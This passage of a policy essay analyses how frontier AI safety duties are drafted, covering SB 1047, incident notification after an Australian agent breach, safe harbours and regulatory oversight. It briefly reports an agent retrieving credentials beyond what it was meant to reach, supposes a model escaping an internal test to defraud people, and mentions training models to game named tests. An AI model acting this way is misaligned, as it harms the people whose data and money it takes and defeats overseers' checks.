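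A new Australian AI safety regulator would enforce duties on security controls, independent evaluation and incident notification (White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*), but the government does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027. Existing regulators might be able to act sooner. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, argues that cybersecurity frameworks already apply to frontier companies and that people have largely overlooked them (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

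Industry practice changed first. On 6 October, 26 days after the email, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He said he now thought it better to notify people before it had all the facts, and that OpenAI had made its incident reporting immediate. The company had also added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

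OpenAI's notice was inaccurate even though the company had waited to send it. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. This supports Kwon's new view that a company should give notice early and correct it later.

These changes apply only to OpenAI, which can reverse them. Its notification of affected agencies was also inconsistent in September. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had identified activity affecting four agencies by mid-August, but told two of them on 10 September, one on 18 September and the last on 24 September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, so a common practice on notification seems achievable. Agreement on containment seems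 further off, because restricting an agent's access can make it less useful and companies may disagree about how much usefulness to give up.

OpenAI is also setting up a taskforce of Australian experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026, and the PM&C review recommends that the government engage with it. The experts will not work for OpenAI, which reduces the risk of capture. But OpenAI, which itself gave notice late, will have created a group that helps define when notice is late. The review also suggests that the government explore staff exchanges with frontier developers. These could give officials expertise they badly need, but could also make them more dependent on the companies they may have to regulate.

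### Comparing the channels

In the Medicare case, the fastest channel also had the least authority. The table compares the channels more generally. Its ratings are judgments based on a few examples, and they could differ under a particular law.

| | Court decisions | Official guidance and rules | Industry practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow. *Garcia* settled without a ruling on breach. | Medium. The EU Code took 11 months, but detailed data security rules took nearly two decades. | Fast. OpenAI changed its reporting policy within weeks. |
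| Specificity | Usually low. Juries give no reasons, and courts abandoned Holmes's precise crossing rule. | High for deadlines and encryption, low for trade-offs. HSE never set a figure for "gross disproportion". | Mixed. Most frameworks promise security for model weights, but some still aim for "acceptable" risk. |
| Binding force | Strong for the parties. Other companies are bound only by precedent from higher courts. | Varies from Japan's non-binding guidance to EU fines. | Weak. Custom is usually only evidence, unless a statute makes companies follow their frameworks. |
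| Exposure to capture | Low. Many separate courts are hard to influence, but companies can settle cases they might lose. | Medium. Officials depend on developers' knowledge, and IVOs would depend on their clients' fees. | High. Developers choose the practices that courts may later use to judge them. |
| Cost of error | Limited for one verdict, high for a bad precedent such as Holmes's crossing rule. Either comes too late for the first victims. | High, because one mistake affects every company, but officials can correct guidance in weeks. | High. If all developers cut testing together, no careful competitor remains to expose the mistake. |

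## Drafting choices for safety obligations

The wording of a safety duty affects how much of its meaning courts, officials and companies will each supply. Drafting that wording involves several choices that can be made separately, rather than a single choice between a vague phrase and a detailed rule. For example, SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, kept the open phrase "reasonable care" and surrounded it with more specific provisions.

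### The four considerations in SB 1047

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" before releasing a model. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed that protocol
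- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive". Lawyers would have known which evidence to collect, and a company could have compared its protocol with its rivals' before releasing anything. But the list did not assign the considerations weights. If each one counts either for or against the company, there are 16 possible combinations, and all four favor the same side in only two. In the other 14, the judge has to decide which considerations matter more. Some of those combinations would be rare, because a company that manages risk rigorously seldom has a poor protocol, but a company could plausibly have an excellent protocol and follow it badly.

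The list also left out the cost of a precaution, which is central to Learned Hand's formula. A judge could probably have considered cost anyway, since the list was not exhaustive and courts have long treated cost as part of reasonable care. A drafter who wants judges to consider cost should still list it.

The best argument for a bare phrase such as "reasonable care" is that judges can apply it to dangers and precautions that legislators never thought of. SB 1047 left judges most of that freedom. A non-exhaustive list seems better than a bare phrase in a new field, where few judges or jurors know what careful work looks like, but it adds less predictability than its length suggests.

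### Conditions, illustrations and benchmarks

Drafters also have to decide whether a company must meet every condition or whether a court should weigh them together. SB 1047 used both approaches. Before training a model, a developer needed reasonable cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down promptly and a written protocol. All three were required, so even a superb protocol could not make up for having no way to shut the model down. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would instead have weighed the bill's four considerations together.

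Cumulative conditions, which must all be met, work best for precautions that nothing else can replace, while weighing is better for matters of degree, such as the quality of a protocol. But under cumulative conditions one small failure can decide a case, as critics of the WTO's reading of the three-step test complained, and if a court weighs everything together, impressive paperwork may make up for a missing safeguard.

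Worked examples can help engineers more than another adjective, but SB 1047 contained none. The photocopying example of 1967 made the role of payment fairly clear but left the quantities vague. Examples work better in pairs that differ by one fact and explain why that fact matters. For instance, guidance could say that a developer that changes only the layout of its chatbot's website need not repeat its tests for biological weapons risks. It could add that a developer that connects the same model to protein-design software must repeat them, because the software may give users abilities that the model alone did not.

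The main objections to examples are that readers may treat them as the limits of the duty and that they become dated. Both problems are smaller if the examples are in guidance that officials can revise rather than in the statute.

A duty can also measure care against common practice, the best practice in the industry or an independent benchmark. Suppose five developers of similar models test their safeguards for 5, 10, 10, 15 and 40 days. Common practice, taken as the median, is 10 days, and best practice is 40. If a sound independent study finds that nearly all serious weaknesses appear within 20 days, a common-practice standard would require half as much testing as it should, and a best-practice standard would require twice as much as it should.

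Common practice is the easiest to establish and clearly feasible, but companies can lower it by cutting their testing. Best practice is harder to erode, but it may reflect one company's unusual wealth or caution. SB 1047 made comparison with other developers one of the four considerations, and separately required developers to "consider" industry best practices and official guidance.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, favours an independent benchmark. A regulator would use its own judgment to set minimum standards, and could require more than most companies do. This is the best option if the regulator knows enough to set them well, but a regulator that doesn't may choose standards with less justification than the industry's.

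### Interpreters, evidence and time

SB 1047 gave the job of interpreting its standard to California's Government Operations Agency, which had to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under," the developers' duties. It had to be approved by a nine-member board whose members could not have a financial interest in the companies the board regulated.

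This was one of the bill's best features, but penalties for harmful violations could apply from 1 January 2026, a year before the first guidance was due. A drafter could instead start the penalties six months after the guidance appears, although a slow agency would then delay the penalties too.

A deadline therefore needs a fallback in case it is missed. If California's agency had failed to update the bill's computing threshold on time, the original threshold would have stayed in force. The fallback in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law favours developers. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that government evaluators would test a model before release, but the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators did not finish in time. As an example of how long definitions can take, Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no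 settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. A company that skips a test avoids creating evidence the state would need to prove a safeguard inadequate, but it hurts its own case if it has to prove that its safeguards were adequate. SB 1047 kept the usual burden, so the attorney general would have had to prove a violation. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators later discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable steps from developers.

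The main objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that nobody can prove a model safe against every possible misuse. A compromise would shift the burden only when a developer has departed from its own protocol or failed to keep required records.

When officials publish the reasons for a decision about one company, other companies can use them as guidance. The California Legislature required developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It did not require officials to explain why they found a protocol good enough, which is what other developers would most want to know. Reasons can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so some redaction is necessary. Khan suggests giving the regulator a confidential full version and having someone settle disputes over what the public version leaves out.

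Finally, a statute needs a way to update its duties. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that many computing thresholds were written before "reasoning" models appeared and would have missed those models, although they were plainly at the frontier. SB 1047 required yearly updates to its threshold, but it referred to the US AI Safety Institute by name, and the Commerce Department renamed that body the following year.

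ARI would have the regulator review its standards on a fixed cycle, and the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Regular review keeps requirements current, but it also gives companies repeated chances to lobby for weaker ones. To guard against this, ARI would bar any review from reducing the margin of safety already achieved. The regulator could still replace an obsolete test with one that protected the public at least as well, but it would need some way to measure that protection.

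### One duty in three drafts

A hypothetical dispute shows how much these choices matter. A developer's protocol requires a ten-day test for biological weapons risks before each release. The developer fine-tunes a model to write better code and releases the new version without repeating the test, relying on the previous version's results. The test would have cost $300,000, and four of the developer's five main rivals repeat such tests after similar changes. Three weeks later, outside researchers find that the new version helps with dangerous requests that the old one refused. The state sues, although nobody has been harmed.

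The first draft is one line:

> A developer shall implement appropriate safeguards.

The parties might first argue about whether a test is a safeguard, since it only measures a danger. If the judge decides that it is, the state would still have to show that relying on old results was inappropriate. The company would answer that it changed only the model's coding ability, and either side could win.

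The second draft adds considerations:

> A developer shall take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, including evaluations before release. A court shall consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, the cost of the precaution, whether the developer followed its own protocol, and the practice of comparable developers. None of these is conclusive.

A test now clearly counts as a reasonable precaution, because it cost little compared with the possible harm, the company's own protocol required it, and most rivals would have done it. The state will probably win, but the company's engineers could not have been sure of that on release day, because a judge might have accepted that the update was minor.

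The third draft keeps all of the second and adds a rule:

> Before releasing a new or modified model, a developer must complete each evaluation on the regulator's current list. It may omit an evaluation only if, before release, it records evidence that the change could not materially increase the risk concerned. The developer must prove this and publish its reasons within 30 days. The regulator must revise the list every six months. An evaluation leaves the list after 18 months unless the regulator renews it.

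If the biological test is on the list, the company loses because it recorded no evidence before the release. Its engineers could have predicted this without a lawyer. The table shows how the outcome changes with different facts.

| Change to the facts | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uncertain | State probably wins | State wins |
| Company recorded good evidence that the update added no risk | Company probably wins | Company probably wins | Company wins if its evidence persuades the court |
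| The test is not on the regulator's list | Uncertain | State probably wins | State probably wins, under the general duty |

The last row shows why the third draft keeps the general duty. Without it, the company could legally ignore any danger the regulator had not yet listed.

The exception for minor updates is just as important. Ball observes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. A company that ran a ten-day test for each of 50 updates a year would need 500 days of testing, so it would have to run many tests at once or release far fewer updates, including fewer security fixes. But if the exception is too easy to use, companies will describe every update as minor. The regulator could reduce that risk by publishing paired examples and checking a sample of the reasons companies record.

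### From principles to rules

The third draft depends on a regulator that can write a good list. Schuett and colleagues did not think such a regulator existed in 2024, so they proposed that legislators start with principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Most requirements would become more specific as good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise. A few could be specific rules from the start, such as a rule listing the categories of information developers must report.

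Close oversight is essential to the proposal by Schuett and colleagues. Regulators might require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before the developer deploys it. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent experts would also test models and check whether companies followed their policies. Schuett and colleagues wanted governments to urgently hire people who could judge this work.

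They acknowledge that regulation can also move from detailed rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began doing this in the 1990s, because their rules had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome. But those regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the US military had developed nuclear technology, and AI regulators don't have that advantage.

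American states have since given companies the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues wanted, but with little of the oversight. Bullock describes xAI's framework under SB 53 as "barebones" and sees no realistic way for California to make the company provide as much detail as its competitors. This is a good reason not to enact principles before there is a regulator able to supervise them, but it is not a fair test of the proposal, since Schuett and colleagues never recommended leaving companies to interpret principles on their own. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 also affect AI governance elsewhere.

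Schuett and colleagues also assumed that frontier developers could cope with regulatory uncertainty because they are few and rich. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticises the lack of due process and the use of powers not designed for AI. Wealth may help a company survive such an order but not predict it. Regulating by principles therefore requires procedural limits on officials as well as officials with expertise.

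The assumption that safety practices are immature is now more accurate for some risks than for others. Nearly every published framework includes a commitment to secure model weights, so a regulator could reasonably start writing minimum security rules. By contrast, Khan notes that there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI accelerating its own development). A detailed rule on either would probably be premature.

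Congress may be moving closer to the oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommended. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills under consideration by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Two weeks earlier, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office had released only an outline of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before each release. The White House's AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Whether this oversight works will depend on how quickly the government and auditors can find enough people who understand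 the models.

### Safe harbours

A drafter can also make a duty more certain by protecting companies that take specified steps. Ohio did this for data security, and Ball proposes something similar for frontier AI.

In Ball's scheme, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people.

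Ball mainly argues that, without such a scheme, judges and jurors with "no particular expertise" will probably write the first standards, that the facts of whichever cases reach them will determine what those standards cover, and that one bad ruling could set back the American industry. Ball also compares developers to telephone companies, which are not liable when criminals use the phone to commit fraud. The comparison is only partly convincing because a model, unlike a telephone line, may supply the knowledge that makes a crime possible, and its developer can test for that before release.

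ARI rejects safe harbours for developers. The government would set minimum standards and judge whether each company's framework met them, but passing would give a company neither immunity nor a presumption that it had been careful. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations also asked for more scrutiny of models before companies use them internally. Contrary to Ball's approach, a House Democrat's draft would make it easier to sue developers, Law360 reported in October.

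The difference arises partly because Ball's scheme is voluntary and so has to reward participation, while ARI's standards would be compulsory. ARI's approach leaves developers responsible for dangers the regulator missed, but a company that followed every official standard could still lose in court, which may seem unfair.

A safe harbour can keep a legal duty from rising as safety practice improves. Suppose a certified developer has passed Test A, as its private body requires. A better Test B then becomes available for $2 million and would prevent $30 million in expected harm from misuse. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer has good reason to buy Test B, assuming that victims could prove their claims. Under a full safe harbour, buying it would not reduce the developer's liability, because leaving it out is probably careless but not grossly negligent. If the private body takes 16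 months to require Test B and the developer releases a major model every four months, it could release four models using only Test A.

Ball mentions a weaker version, in which certification creates only a presumption of reasonable care. Victims could overcome that presumption by showing that a careful developer would have used Test B. If they succeeded half the time, the developer would expect to pay $15 million for skipping the test, still much more than the test costs. Another version would give full protection only below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Either would guard against catastrophic risks better than full immunity, although companies would have less reason to join.

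Full immunity would do less harm if the standards behind it changed quickly. Ball expects competing private bodies to improve their methods, and the commission could revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its immunity, which gives companies a reason to avoid lax bodies. But officials may hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so would also expose careful companies to lawsuits. Ohio gives businesses a year to adopt a revised framework, which limits the delay after a revision but doesn't ensure that the framework is revised.

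### Fair notice and box-ticking

Companies sometimes object that an open standard is unfair because they learn what it requires only after breaking it. In the United States, this can be a constitutional argument because due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids. The argument is fairly weak against a civil duty of reasonable care, since the *Wyndham* court rejected a similar one about data security and frontier developers know more than anyone about the risks of their models. It is stronger against criminal penalties, for which courts usually expect clearer wording, and against orders to a particular company, as *LabMD* showed.

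Drafters can limit the penalties for violating a reasonableness standard. Under SB 1047, the main civil penalty would have applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million. For violations that didn't meet the conditions for this penalty, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to change its conduct.

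The practical objection is more persuasive, because a law can give constitutionally fair notice and still leave engineers unsure what it requires. Besides issuing guidance before penalties begin, a regulator could answer companies' questions in advance and promise not to penalise a company that disclosed all the relevant facts and relied on the answer. This seems manageable because there are so few frontier developers. The regulator would have to publish a version of each answer so that the largest companies don't learn how it interprets the law while others remain uninformed.

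Critics of detailed rules worry that companies will satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on a test that the law names. But vague wording does not prevent superficial compliance either, as xAI's framework shows. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and Bullock doubts that this wording can guarantee effective audits when developers pay the auditors. Having someone competent check the substance of compliance probably matters more than how detailed the requirement is.

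California's SB 1047 included a good safeguard against box-ticking. It required a senior officer to sign a statement each year assessing the risk that following the company's own protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. An officer could write a bland assessment, but it would look bad in court if an accident then happened in a way the company's engineers had already warned about.

Rules will go out of date even with expiry dates and regular reviews. A general duty of care in addition to the rules limits the damage, because a company cannot defend itself merely by passing a test it knows is obsolete. However, this duty leaves companies with less certainty than rules alone would. A fair compromise would be to exempt a company from penalties if it followed the current rules in good faith, while still letting injured people sue it for compensation.
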